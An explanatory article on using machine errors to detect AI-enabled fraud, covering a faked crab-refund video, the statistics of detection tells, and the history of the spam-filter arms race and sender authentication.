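# Telltale machine errors as a way to detect AI-enabled fraud

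## What makes a machine error useful for detecting fraud

Fraudsters use generative AI (models that produce text, images, video or speech) to write messages, build websites and fake evidence. These models make mistakes, which sometimes expose the fraud. On 17 November 2025, a customer in southern China bought eight live crabs from an online seller surnamed Gao. The next day the customer reported that six had died and sent photographs and videos as proof. Gao refunded 195 yuan, about $27, and then looked at the evidence again. The legs stood up too stiffly, and the abdominal flaps sat at angles that did not fit a natural death. One video showed two males and four females, while another showed three of each. Gao had shipped four males and four females, so either count was possible, but the two videos contradicted each other because they were supposed to show the same six crabs. Police in Guangzhou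 confirmed that the buyer had made the video synthetically on a phone and detained the buyer for eight days (Li, 2025, *Police punish shopper after AI video used in fake crab claim*).

Gao's evidence was strong because honest footage of the same six crabs could not have shown it. Most machine errors are weaker evidence, and many become less useful over time. How quickly this happens depends on where the error comes from and how often honest material has the same feature.

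### Kinds of tell

A tell is an observable feature that is more common in fraudulent material than in honest material. If honest people start to produce the feature just as often, it is no longer a tell, however odd it looks.

The crabs are an example of a capability-gap error, a mistake a machine makes because it cannot yet do better. The generator (the AI model that made the video) could produce a passable crab but could not keep six of them the same from one clip to the next. A fake face that never blinks is another example.

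A style trace is a regularity in AI output that comes from how developers trained the model, and it is not a mistake. *Loose-lipped neural networks and lazy scammers*, published on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, gives the example of "delve", which OpenAI's models used so often that some readers took it for proof of machine writing. A leftover is text or code that a careless user of AI failed to remove, such as a chatbot's apology that a scammer left on a fake cryptocurrency page because they did not read the output.

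An outside signal is evidence that does not lie in the content: the sending server, the payment route, the history of an account. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared 2,432 Twitter accounts and found that the automated ones were 1,429 days old on average, against 2,420 days for the human ones. An operator can have a language model rewrite every post, but the date on which the account opened stays where it was. (Operators can buy old accounts, at a price.)

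Some tells come from the fraud itself. Phishing uses messages or websites that pose as a trusted party to obtain passwords, money or data. It has to get the reader to do something, so the pressure to click or pay is there whether a person or a model wrote the words.

A better model will probably keep details consistent, such as those of the crabs. It may overuse the same words as the previous model, or different ones. Improving the model doesn't make scammers proofread its output, but if it refuses fewer requests, they will have fewer refusal messages to miss.

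### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 1,000 out of a million messages are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of all messages that are fraudulent, is 0.1%. Suppose also that a certain tell appears in 60% of the fraudulent messages and 2% of the honest ones, and that a detector flags every message that has it. The detector's detection rate, the share of fraudulent messages it flags, is 60%, and its false positive rate, the share of honest messages it flags, is 2%.

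The detector flags 600 frauds and 2% of the 999,000 honest messages, which is 19,980. Only 2.9% of the 20,580 flagged messages are fraud, so a reviewer would open about 34 of them to find one fraud.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the tell is in fraud than in honest material. Here it is 60% divided by 2%, or 30. Multiplying the odds of fraud before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds start at 1 to 999 and become 30 to 999, which is the same 2.9% probability. The tell makes fraud almost thirty times more probable, but the message is still about 97% likely to be honest.

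The same tell is much more useful where fraud is common. If one message in ten were fraudulent, 77% of the flagged messages would be fraud. A seller examining a disputed refund claim may be much closer to that situation than a mail provider scanning all its users' mail. A second tell with a likelihood ratio of 30 would also help, raising the 2.9% to about 47%, but only if it occurred independently of the first, which two tells from the same model usually do not.

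The table shows what happens when the two rates move.

| | Frauds with the tell | Honest messages with the tell | True flags | False flags | Likelihood ratio | Share of flagged messages that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 2% | 600 | 19,980 | 30 | 2.9% |
| Fraudsters cut the tell | 10% | 2% | 100 | 19,980 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Honest people start producing it | 60% | 30% | 600 | 299,700 | 2 | 0.2% |

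False positives of this kind turn up in real measurements. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang et al., 2025) estimated how much of the text in several large collections came from language models. Its method gave a baseline of 1.5% for consumer complaints written before ChatGPT appeared, when the true figure was presumably about zero. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) found the same problem on web pages. For the years before language models were widely used, a detector's raw output put the share of AI text well above the paper's corrected estimate. The false positive rate also varied with the material. One detector produced fewer false positives than another on .gov and .edu sites but more on .com sites, so a rate that a vendor measures on one kind of text may not hold for another.

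### Three causes of decay

A machine error becomes less useful for detecting fraud as models improve and make it less often. Early fake faces had distorted teeth, or glasses that merged into the skin. According to the Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), such errors have become far less common. Researchers there and at UNSW Sydney showed real and AI-generated faces to 125 people, 36 of whom were exceptionally good at recognising faces. People of average ability did only slightly better than chance, and the exceptional group did slightly better than they did. The researchers had already removed images with obvious flaws, so the experiment measures how well people detect fakes without those flaws, not how many fakes in circulation still have them.

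In the table's middle row, a better model can cut the share of fraudulent messages with the tell from 60% to 10%. But if the honest messages with the tell come from the same models, the rates in fraudulent and honest messages both fall, say to 6% and 0.2%. The likelihood ratio is still 30, and 2.9% of flagged messages are still fraud. The tell is as reliable as before, but it is nearly useless because it appears so rarely that the detector finds only 60 of 1,000 frauds.

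**Fraudsters remove tells on purpose, and they don't need a new model to do it.** OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes scam operations, probably based in Cambodia, that used a one-line instruction to make ChatGPT remove em-dashes from its output. The em-dash had become a popular sign of machine writing, and OpenAI suggests that the scammers may have been reacting to online talk about such signs or to earlier bans. More generally, Securelist notes that software can automatically replace telltale words with equivalents. Publicizing a tell therefore alerts scammers as well as potential victims.

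Fraudsters can most easily remove features that the fraud doesn't depend on. They can take the dashes out of a message, for example, but they can't take out the request for money without defeating the fraud.

**Honest people adopt the same tools.** This can make the error a weaker sign of fraud even if fraudsters change nothing. In the table's bottom row, the detection rate is still 60%, but there are fifteen times as many false flags. Anyone who tracks only the share of frauds caught will miss the decline.

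The 30% in that row is invented but plausible. By August 2024, Liang and colleagues attributed to language models about 18% of the text of consumer financial complaints and about 24% of the text on one press-release service. Growth had levelled off by then, which they interpreted as either saturation or newer models writing text their method could no longer detect. Growth on the web as a whole has since sped up. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before.

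Many people also write with AI at work. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* describes a Gallup survey from the second quarter of 2026, in which 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs and 51% of those users wrote or edited with it, which is roughly a quarter of the workforce. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 40% of long LinkedIn posts are AI-generated. In the paper's own data, authors who increased their use of AI received 5.6% more reactions and comments per post afterwards, while those who cut back received 6.4% fewer. Authors who see these figures have little reason to stop using AI, although the figures are correlations and longer posts account for much of the link between AI writing and engagement.

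These figures show how much honest material could now contain a tell, but not how often any particular tell appears, since not every AI-edited page contains the word "delve".

When honest people also use AI to write, even signs of fraud that have nothing to do with machines can become less useful. In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) scored phishing and honest messages for combinations of persuasion techniques, such as an appeal to authority together with scarcity. In human-written text, every combination scored higher in phishing, though the effects were modest, from 0.107 to 0.304 on a scale where 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. In AI-written text, only two combinations still scored higher in phishing, with effects below 0.04. Seven showed no significant difference, and twelve scored slightly higher in honest messages.

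The models raised the persuasion scores of phishing messages and, for most combinations, raised those of honest messages even more. Some of the shift may come from differences between the collections of messages, which Chen and colleagues could not fully separate from the effect of AI authorship. Still, Wu and colleagues saw something similar on LinkedIn, where the heaviest users of AI asked readers to share in 5.6% of their posts and the lightest users in 2.2%. If honest messages use as much persuasion as fraudulent ones, persuasion no longer helps to tell them apart. In the twelve reversed cases, the likelihood ratio has presumably fallen below 1, so a flag would be slight evidence that the sender is honest.

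### Why detecting AI is not detecting fraud

Suppose a detector recognised AI writing perfectly, and fraudsters used AI for half their messages while honest people used it for a quarter of theirs. Out of the same million messages, the detector would flag 500 frauds and 249,750 honest messages, so fraud would make up only 0.2% of the flags. It would also miss the 500 frauds that people wrote without AI. Even perfect detection of AI writing does not establish whether the sender is attempting fraud.

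People also use AI against fraud. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that ChatGPT was being used to identify scams up to three times more often than to carry them out. Confusing AI use with fraud would also harm some groups more than others. Liang and colleagues found somewhat more AI writing in complaints from areas with fewer university graduates (19.9% against 17.4%). A bank that treated machine-sounding letters as suspect would therefore turn away some of the people who most wanted help writing them.

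In the crab case, though, finding AI did mean finding fraud, because the buyer offered the video as a record of real events, and a synthetic record of dead crabs is false evidence. Someone who sends an email isn't claiming to have chosen its words. Even a fake video doesn't prove that the whole complaint is false. Li also describes a shoe seller in Yiwu who asked a customer complaining of loose stitching to cut up the shoes on camera. The customer sent what looked like an AI-generated clip, and cut up the real pair only when the seller insisted. The clip was false evidence that the shoes had been destroyed, but the stitching may still have come loose.

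### The fakes nobody notices

People recognize a fake image when it has an obvious error, such as a six-fingered hand, but they take successful fakes for photographs and so don't count them. Mindwise, a psychology blog from Groningen, points out that people can come to think AI content is easy to spot, and raises the question of what happens when someone designs it to escape detection.

Suppose 1,000 fake photographs circulate, 100 of them have a visible flaw, and viewers recognise those 100 and no others. Every identified fake has the flaw, so the flaw looks like a perfect guide, even though its detection rate is only 10%. If a new model then reduces the number of flawed fakes to 10 in 1,000, every identified fake still has the flaw. The only change viewers notice is that fakes seem rarer, which falsely reassures them.

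People can therefore remain confident in a tell after it has stopped working. In the face experiment, participants were consistently confident in their ability, even when their scores didn't justify it. Amy Dawel, one of the researchers, attributed this partly to experience with popular image tools, which produce less realistic images than the most advanced face generators. The only way to learn a tell's real detection rate is to test it on fakes identified by other means, such as fakes that researchers generated themselves or that police confirmed from a suspect's phone.

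Official statistics can have the same blind spot. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that referred to AI, with reported losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. The bureau warns that increasingly lifelike chat generators and deepfakes are making fraud harder to detect, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. But the trade publication PPC Land explains that analysts applied the AI label only when the person complaining had mentioned AI, so a victim completely fooled by a cloned voice would be missing from the AI count. For investment fraud, the labelled losses were $632 million out of more than $8.6 billion, about 7%. The FBI took the gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but some of the remaining 93% surely involved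 no AI, and that share cannot be worked out from complaints that depend on what victims noticed.

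## Spam wording and formatting errors, 1998 to 2010

Long before generative AI, spammers used software to write, disguise and send messages in bulk. The software made mistakes, such as stamping messages with impossible dates or forging Microsoft Outlook's identification codes in the wrong format. Filter developers turned hundreds of these mistakes into detection rules, and a few people kept large archives of spam. Researchers could therefore count how often a mistake that exposed spam in 2002 still appeared years later. AI-enabled fraud is too recent to have such a long record.

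Spam is a wider category than fraud. It included phishing and the "Nigerian" scam, in which the sender asks for help moving money out of a bank account, but much of it advertised pills or mortgages that somebody really hoped to sell. Still, spammers and fraudsters both gain by looking honest, and both can rewrite a message that a filter blocks.

### How early filters scored a message

The earliest filters deleted any message that contained a listed phrase. This was easy at first because spam was predictable. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, recalls subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!" and messages with "nobody" in the recipient field. But a rule catches only the phrase it lists, so a rule against "Free softwares!!" misses "Cheap softwares!!", as Brian Hayes points out in *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (American Scientist, 2007).

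From the late 1990s, developers also built filters that learned from examples, usually with a method called Naive Bayes. Someone sorts old mail into spam and honest messages, and the program counts how often each word occurs in each group to give the word a likelihood ratio. For each new message, the program starts from the base-rate odds of spam and multiplies them by the ratio of each word in the message. The method is called "naive" because it wrongly treats the words as independent.

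Here is an example with invented figures. Half of all mail is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1. The word "free" appears in 40% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, a ratio of 8, and "mortgage" appears in 5% of spam and 0.5% of legitimate mail, a ratio of 10. A message with both words has odds of 80 to 1, or a 98.8% probability of being spam, so a filter that blocks everything above 95% blocks it. The spammer then adds the word "meeting", which appears in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, a ratio of 0.1. The odds fall to 8 to 1, or 88.9%, and the message gets through with its offer unchanged. A full Naive Bayes filter may also count the words that are missing. Real spammers added many more such words, and some padded their messages with paragraphs of Dickens or Defoe.

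SpamAssassin, a free filter that many mail servers used, relied heavily on hand-written rules, but no ordinary rule was enough to classify a message as spam by itself. The program added up the scores of all the rules that a message matched and classified it as spam if the total passed a threshold, usually 5.0. One rule looked for misspellings such as "Viaggra". Others checked whether shared databases already listed the message as bulk mail. In SpamAssassin's own list of tests for its 2.6 series, a message that three such databases recognised could collect 4.579 points (0.899 + 1.552 + 1.806 + 0.322) if the user had switched on network checks but not the Bayesian component. A formatting fault worth another half a point would then be enough to classify the message as spam.

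Adding scores is close to what Naive Bayes does, because multiplying likelihood ratios is the same as adding their logarithms. In both systems, a spammer who removes one fault from a message may still leave enough others for the filter to catch it.

### Spammers' reactions at Hotmail

Microsoft trained its first spam filter on mail that 20 users had sorted by hand, then did not change it for many months. Words like "free" and "money" remained good indicators of spam for a long time. As filters spread, spammers learned which words to avoid and which innocent ones to add, and Microsoft had to keep collecting new examples. By 2007, Hotmail, its web-based mail service, was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message as spam or good mail.

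In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail hid words by replacing ordinary letters with their numerical codes in HTML, the markup language of web pages. A word such as "free" looked normal to the reader, but a simple filter could not recognize it. Legitimate senders rarely encode ordinary letters this way, so the codes were an excellent sign of spam. Hotmail and other providers started to detect them, and by 2004 the technique's share had fallen to 0%.

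Over the same period, the share of spam that split words by putting HTML comments or other invisible tags between the letters grew from 7% to 15%. Spammers can do this in many ways, some of them difficult for a filter to recognise, whereas the letter codes all look much alike. They thus dropped the letter codes, which had stopped working, and made more use of invisible tags.

These figures come from two samples taken about a year apart, so the letter codes took at most about a year to disappear and may have done so in a few weeks. Over the same period, the total number of tells grew. The average number of tricks per spam message rose from 1.33 to 1.73, according to a SpamAssassin developer's notes on the conference talk that presented the comparison, published by Apache (2004). Decoy links to respectable websites, absent in 2003, appeared in 10% of spam a year later.

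The tricks spammers used to hide suspicious words could themselves help filters identify spam. According to Fawcett, some filters removed the stray punctuation and fake tags before analysing a message, then counted them as further evidence of spam. *Novelty, Trends and Questions* (Graham-Cumming, 2004) examined 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos had collected between July 2003 and April 2004. About 80% contained some trick, but the share with none was rising, and some spammers had realised that tricks made their mail easier to spot. HTML comments were becoming less common, while invisible text, such as white letters on a white background, stayed popular. The decline in comments seems to contradict Hotmail's figures, but Hotmail counted comments together with other tags, and spammers may have moved from comments to those other tags.

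Sometimes spammers reacted in much less than a year. Some techniques worked well when Hotmail's developers tested them on a broad range of stored mail, but spammers adapted within a week of deployment. Anyone could open a Hotmail account, so a spammer could send test messages to one, change them until they got through, and then start the bulk mailing. Tests on stored spam could not have revealed this problem, because the people who wrote that spam had not yet encountered the new filter.

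### Testing old filters on new spam

*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) covers twelve years and hundreds of rules, compared with a year and a few tricks in the Hotmail figures. The researchers ran six releases of SpamAssassin, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The messages came from the Spam Archive, which collects mail sent to addresses that exist only to attract spam. The researchers kept the rules that examined the message and its technical headers. They switched off every rule that consulted a blocklist or other outside information, because they could not always recover the blocklists' earlier contents.

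SpamAssassin's developers dropped 347 of the 655 rules in their October 2002 release within nine months, and 315 of the 591 rules in its successor by the following summer. In later releases, they dropped between a quarter and a half of the inherited rules. They may have dropped some rules for flagging too much legitimate mail, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how fast spam changed.

The spam itself gives a better measure. For every release except the last, the newly added rules matched fewer and fewer faults per message in the years that followed. The last release, in 2009, was probably too recent for spammers to have reacted. Matches declined most slowly for rules added in the 2002 release.

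The averages hide large differences between faults. The table shows the share of spam with each fault before and after the first release that detected it.

| Fault | Release | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook message ID in an invalid format | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Sender's address ending in numbers | 2002 | 19% | 6% |
| Message ID with a telltale run of zeros | 2003 | 15% | 0% |
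| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| HTML with no plain-text version | 2003 | 28% | 18% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Server greeting that consists of four numbers | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
| Server greeting typical of a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
| Server greeting without a domain name | 2009 | 3% | 9% |

A server greeting is the name a computer sends to identify itself when it delivers mail. Guerra and colleagues list the ten faults that grew most after detection, and five of them concern the greeting, compared with none of the ten that shrank most. This is probably because the author of a spam program can correct a date format once for all its users, while the greeting often depends on the machine that sends the mail. By the mid-2000s many spammers were renting hijacked home computers, which they had not set up themselves. Greeting faults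 are therefore more like outside signals, such as blocklists and sender authentication, than mistakes in wording.

Illegal characters in the subject line don't fit this explanation. The spammer chooses the subject, and removing the characters seems easy. Yet the fault became less common only for a short time after the 2003 release, then became more common, and didn't decline again until after 2008. Nobody seems to have established why.

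### What the before-and-after figures leave open

The table can't show whether filters eliminated the faults in its top half, because there is no comparison group of similar faults that filters ignored. Developers also tend to write rules against whatever is common at the time. Guerra and colleagues found that a kind of spam usually got effective rules after it had passed about 10% of the total. A fault chosen at its peak will often decline afterwards, even if the filters have no effect.

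The timing of the HTML disguises' decline is hard to interpret. Their share of spam rose in 2003 and began to fall slowly at the end of that year. SpamAssassin's rules against them first appeared in a 2004 release. Guerra and colleagues consider this consistent with filters driving the disguises out, but the release cannot have started a fall that was already under way. Other filters may have started it, as the Hotmail figures suggest.

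The study's most striking result calls for the same caution, because it is based on the number of matching rules, not on detection rates. Version 3.2.0, released in January 2007, had the most matching rules of the six releases for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers quickly abandoned their 2006 habits once the new version came out.

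A change in how the archive collected spam might also explain the drop. Wang, Irani and Pu, who used the same archive in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, asked its owner, Bruce Guenter, about a spike in volume in 2006. He attributed it to one trap that accepted mail for any name at its domain. The trap drew more and more spam, mostly duplicates of messages already in the archive, and Guenter disabled it after 2006. If this mail was especially easy for version 3.2.0 to recognise, disabling the trap could have caused much of the drop. Nobody has published the comparison without that trap, so the size of the effect is unknown.

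Guerra and colleagues also grouped the messages by which releases caught them. The largest group, 41% of the total, was what they call classical spam, which probably named pills and other products openly. Even the 2002 release caught 57% of it, and the two newest caught 97% or more. A second group, 36% of the total, almost completely escaped the first three releases, but the 2007 and 2009 releases caught at least 99% of it. Even so, this group still made up almost half of all spam at the end of the study.

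### Extinction and co-existence

Calton Pu and Steve Webb had already named these patterns in 2006, after following hundreds of SpamAssassin rules month by month. They called it extinction when the share of spam that matched a rule fell to zero or nearly zero, and co-existence when a fault kept a stable share of spam to the end of the period even though filters detected it. A third class, "complex", covered faults that fluctuated or combined both patterns. They classed 48% of the rules as extinct, 13% as co-existing and 39% as complex.

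In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's analysis on 169,274 messages that two South African mail systems had received between 2003 and 2007. They classed 51% of the rules as extinct, 31% as co-existing and 18% as complex. Pu and Webb had not published how they sorted the rules, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own method, and the two studies' similar figures for extinction may not be comparable.

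In their version, a rule gains points for every month in which it matches any spam and loses points for every month in which it matches none. The final months carry by far the most weight, and a rule with no matches in the last month cannot count as co-existing. Oddly, a rule that never matched a message counts as extinct, and one that matched a single message in each of the last two months, and none before, counts as co-existing. The two studies also used different versions of SpamAssassin, which had only 383 tests in common. Both studies found that many faults nearly disappear and some survive detection, but the proportions depend heavily on definitions.

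Spammers differed in how closely they kept up with filters, which may explain why faults that filters caught stayed in use. Guerra and colleagues found spam of several generations in every year they examined. Some senders adopted new tricks early, while others kept using old mailing software, perhaps because they didn't know that filters recognised its output, or because it still worked well enough.

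jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), by SpamAssassin developer Justin Mason, tracks a rule that looked for a certain format in the line separating the parts of a message. The rule matched 17% of the project's spam and none of its legitimate mail. It became public in the project's open code in May 2004 and reached ordinary users in a release that September. If spammers had been reading the code, the share of spam it matched should have started to fall in May, but it stayed roughly level until the release and then declined slowly. The rule still caught a good portion of spam in May 2005.

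Mason suggests that many spammers used pirated copies of their mailing programs and so could not get updates. They may also have cared less about getting past SpamAssassin than about reaching the huge number of potential customers behind the filters of AOL, then a major mail provider. Both reasons are speculation, but they fit the contrast with Hotmail, where evading one filter gave access to millions of inboxes. Honest senders didn't start producing the same fault, so although the rule caught less spam over time, the messages it caught were still spam.

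Spammers also lost very little when a message failed, because they could send a million for a handful of replies. Hayes collected 113 spellings of "Viagra" from about 10,000 spam messages and then searched for them in 88,324 messages received over three years. The misspellings were deliberate disguises, unlike the accidental errors that people look for in phishing. Yet the most common spellings by far were the plain ones, which any filter could find. Strange forms such as "VtAGGReA", apparently generated at random by a program, appeared for a few days in June 2006 and never again. Hayes's own filter put nearly all the Viagra messages in the junk folder, however the word was spelled.

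### Whether spam changed quickly or slowly

Some researchers thought the speed of the arms race was largely a myth. Terry Sullivan led a subgroup of the Anti-Spam Research Group, a forum of internet engineers. In the group's *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003), he reported that spam changed very slowly, based on about 2,500 messages from two and a half years. The pattern was something like the "punctuated equilibrium" of evolutionary biology, in which long stable periods alternate with short bursts of change.

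Sullivan ran SpamAssassin's rules on the messages and applied principal component analysis, which combines many overlapping measurements into a few. According to Guerra and colleagues' summary, two combined measures kept 86% of the information in the rules. One, which held 70%, stayed constant over time, and the other, which held 16%, changed.

However, the data were thin, as the messages came from the personal collection of Thomas Juntunen, who had saved all the spam that reached one person since late 2000. SpamAssassin's rules also covered only the faults its developers had noticed, so the analysis would miss any new trick that had no rule. The 86% is a share of the variation between messages, not a detection rate. When another developer raised this point, Juntunen (2004) agreed and said the aim had been to show how slowly tactics changed. Juntunen added that filtering on the most common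 feature in the collection, a message consisting only of HTML, would by itself stop about 37% of the spam. That figure does not show how much legitimate mail the filter would also stop.

Fawcett's figures from 2002 show that words such as "free" and "click" kept appearing in spam throughout the year, while others surged at particular times. "Nigeria" and "Lagos" rose sharply in a single week in spring, and "Christmas" rose around the holiday. A filter that relied on the words of the latest scam would have needed new words all the time, whereas "free" would have remained a fairly constant sign of spam.

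Large-scale tests at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a US government-supported programme for comparing search and filtering systems, also give some support to the calmer view that newer spam was no harder to filter. The organisers ran old and new learning filters on old and new mail and found that the age of the mail made no material difference to their performance. But filters trained on recent spam did much better than those trained on mail even a few weeks old.

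These two findings are compatible. Spam can change constantly without becoming harder to recognise, as long as the filter keeps learning from new examples. Spammers drop one telltale habit and pick up another, which the filter can learn to use just as well. A fixed list of tells performs worse as these habits change, even if spammers overall get no better at disguising spam.

Sullivan and Hotmail's developers disagree partly because they measured different things. Sullivan looked at the general makeup of one person's spam, most of which probably came from senders who were not trying to beat any particular filter. Hotmail's developers looked at individual tricks used against a filter that spammers were actively probing. Those tricks could change quickly even if the general makeup of spam changed slowly.

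### When a sender bothers to change

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the arms race between a filter and a sender as a formal game. The sender can alter any feature of a message, but each alteration has a cost. The sender looks for the lowest-cost set of alterations that brings the message below the filter's threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than getting through is worth.

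The invented mortgage message from earlier had odds of 80 to 1, and the filter blocked anything above 19 to 1, so the spammer must cut the odds by a factor of a little over four. The spammer will add "meeting", which divides the odds by ten and has almost no drawback. Deleting "free" divides them by eight, which is also enough, but may lose some customers. Deleting "mortgage" would work too, but readers would no longer know what the spammer was selling.

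The choice is harder with real messages because thousands of possible alterations differ in effort and effect. Dalvi and colleagues use logarithms so that the effects can be added together. The task then resembles packing a knapsack, in that the sender must reach a required total with the least effort. Their method quickly finds a nearly optimal answer. If no worthwhile set of changes would bring the message below the threshold, the sender leaves it as it is, which may be one reason so many messages continued to say "Viagra" outright.

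They tested the idea on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer gained 20 units for each message that got through and lost one for each word added or replaced. In another version, the loss for an added word depended on its length. An ordinary Naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam messages when the spammer left them unchanged. The table shows how many it missed once the spammer reacted, and how many an adversary-aware filter missed.

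| Spammer's method | Missed by ordinary filter | Missed by adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Adding innocent words | 481 of 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The adversary-aware filter assumes that spammers disguise their messages well. When a message looks innocent, the filter works out which spam messages the sender could have turned into it with the least effort, and counts their probability toward classifying it as spam. Having just enough innocent words to pass therefore makes a message suspicious. The filter also wrongly flagged fewer honest messages, with none in the two word-adding tests compared with two for the ordinary filter. This is because a spammer who can disguise a message will do so, which means that a message that looks slightly like undisguised spam is probably honest.

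The results are a best case for the defence. Each side knows the other's costs and methods, which Dalvi and colleagues concede is unlikely in practice, and the simulated spammer uses exactly the strategy the filter was built to counter. Real spammers may use other tricks or not know what the filter measures. Even under these conditions, the adversary-aware filter missed 164 messages in the synonym test, compared with 94 for an ordinary filter when nobody was trying to fool it.

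The basic rule about costs and gains is less demanding, and it applies to fraud outside email. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper that builds on the model, gives the example of fraudsters who learn that a huge transaction is likely to attract attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones that still bring in the money.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue for several rounds and found, unexpectedly, that the two sides never settle down. The spammer adds the most innocent words until the filter learns that they now occur in spam, then stops using them. After a while, so little spam contains those words that the filter treats them as innocent again, and the spammer returns to them. The value of these words as evidence therefore rises and falls indefinitely.

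In the real archive, version 3.2.0 of SpamAssassin, which had lost so much ground in 2007, became the best release for detecting a growing share of spam in 2010. Guerra and colleagues suspect that spammers had noticed that the newer version was worse at detecting some old tactics and had gone back to them. They propose running old and new filters together, because deleting the rule against an abandoned trick can make the trick useful again.

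## Spam senders, servers and payments

Spammers can disguise a word in more ways than a filter developer can list, so by the mid-2000s many developers were looking for evidence that a spammer couldn't rewrite. The obvious candidate was the IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet. A spammer can put a false name in the sender line, but the receiving server has to reply to the computer that delivers the mail, so it knows that computer's address. Sending addresses, domain names and the banks that process a spammer's sales are all outside signals. How long such a signal stays useful depends mainly on how easily the spammer can replace it.

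### Blocklists and rented computers

A blocklist is a shared list of IP addresses that have sent spam. A mail server that uses one refuses all mail from those addresses for a time, regardless of how the messages are worded. This sometimes blocks honest senders, because a company can inherit a listed address or share one with a spammer.

Most blocklists were updated only once an hour. Some spammers therefore bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before the next update, then switched to another. A single address could stop being a useful sign of spam within hours, much faster than the disguised words at Hotmail did. Blocklists remained useful only because their operators kept adding addresses.

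Spammers got still more addresses by renting hijacked home computers. Specialists infected the machines with remote-control software and linked them into networks called botnets. In about 2007, at least one operator charged $3 per computer per month. At that price, 10,000 computers cost $30,000 a month, and if each sent only 100 messages a day, the spammer paid a tenth of a cent per message. Listing such machines one by one was slow, but they may have been detectable in other ways, as the growth of odd server greetings suggests.

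Shue, Gupta and colleagues, in *Spamology*, set up a mail domain in September 2008, posted its email addresses on websites and recorded what arrived over 147 days. The 603 spam messages came from 384 IP addresses in 35 countries. Blocking each IP address after its first message would have stopped at most 219 messages, or 36%. The researchers concluded that blocking by IP address may not be worthwhile. That is fair for a small site working alone, but a shared list collects reports from many sites, so it may include an address before that address contacts a particular site.

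Infected computers also hid phishing websites. In *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites*, Moore, Clayton and Stern examined about 4,200 sites first reported in the last week of September 2008. Most were pages on hacked servers or free web hosts, and the host could delete them. But 120 used "fast flux", in which a domain name points to a constantly changing set of infected computers that relay visitors to a hidden server. Cleaning up one computer made no difference, so the only effective remedy was for the registrar, the company through which the criminals had registered the domain, to suspend the domain.

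These 120 sites were 3% of the total but accounted for 68% of the phishing spam in the sample. The spam archive was more likely to miss small campaigns, which may inflate that share. Each site depended on one domain name, no matter how many computers served it. Half of the fast-flux domains lasted less than about a day. Even that was often too long, because criminals sent 85% of the spam for these sites on the first day of a campaign.

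### Matching copies of the same message

Bulk mail is also vulnerable because the sender wants millions of people to read nearly the same thing. Similarity-matching filters collect known spam from users' complaints and trap accounts. They can then reduce each message to a hash, a short code computed from its content, and look for new messages with the same code.

An ordinary hash changes completely if a single character changes, so spammers added random text to each copy. Researchers at AOL then computed several different hashes for each message, so that an altered copy might still match on one of them. Other spammers put their text into a picture, which took too much computing for mail servers to read, and surrounded it with harmless words. They sent identical pictures until filters began matching them. They then varied the pictures at random, and some cut them into pieces that came together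 only on the reader's screen.

Matching remained useful because it worked alongside filters that learned from examples. A spammer who found one message that got past a learning filter could no longer send it unchanged to everyone, and instead needed many variants that all got past the filter too. Random characters were a crude way to produce them. A language model can reword every copy in fluent prose, which probably makes text matching less effective.

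### What authentication proves

An honest company may change its computers or mail provider, but it usually keeps its domain name (the part of an email address after the @ sign) for years. The domain name is therefore a better way to judge a sender, provided nobody else can use it. The original email system didn't prevent forgery, so users who put a shop's address on a safe list to let its receipts skip the spam filter also let in anyone who forged that address.

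SenderID, released in 2004, allowed receiving servers to check whether a message came from the domain it named. Spammers adopted it before most honest senders did. They registered new domains and published the correct records, so their spam passed the check. At first, passing may even have been slight evidence of spam. By 2007, almost 40% of legitimate mail complied with SenderID.

Mail providers now rely on three other standards, which Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Matrix to Metrics*. An email has two sender addresses: one on the "envelope", which the servers use between themselves, and one that the reader sees. The checks work as follows:

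1. **SPF (Sender Policy Framework).** A domain's owner publishes a list of IP addresses that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the domain in the envelope address and checks whether the delivering computer is on its list.
2. **DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail).** The sending server adds a digital signature. The receiving server uses it to check which domain signed the message and whether anyone has since altered the body or the signed headers.
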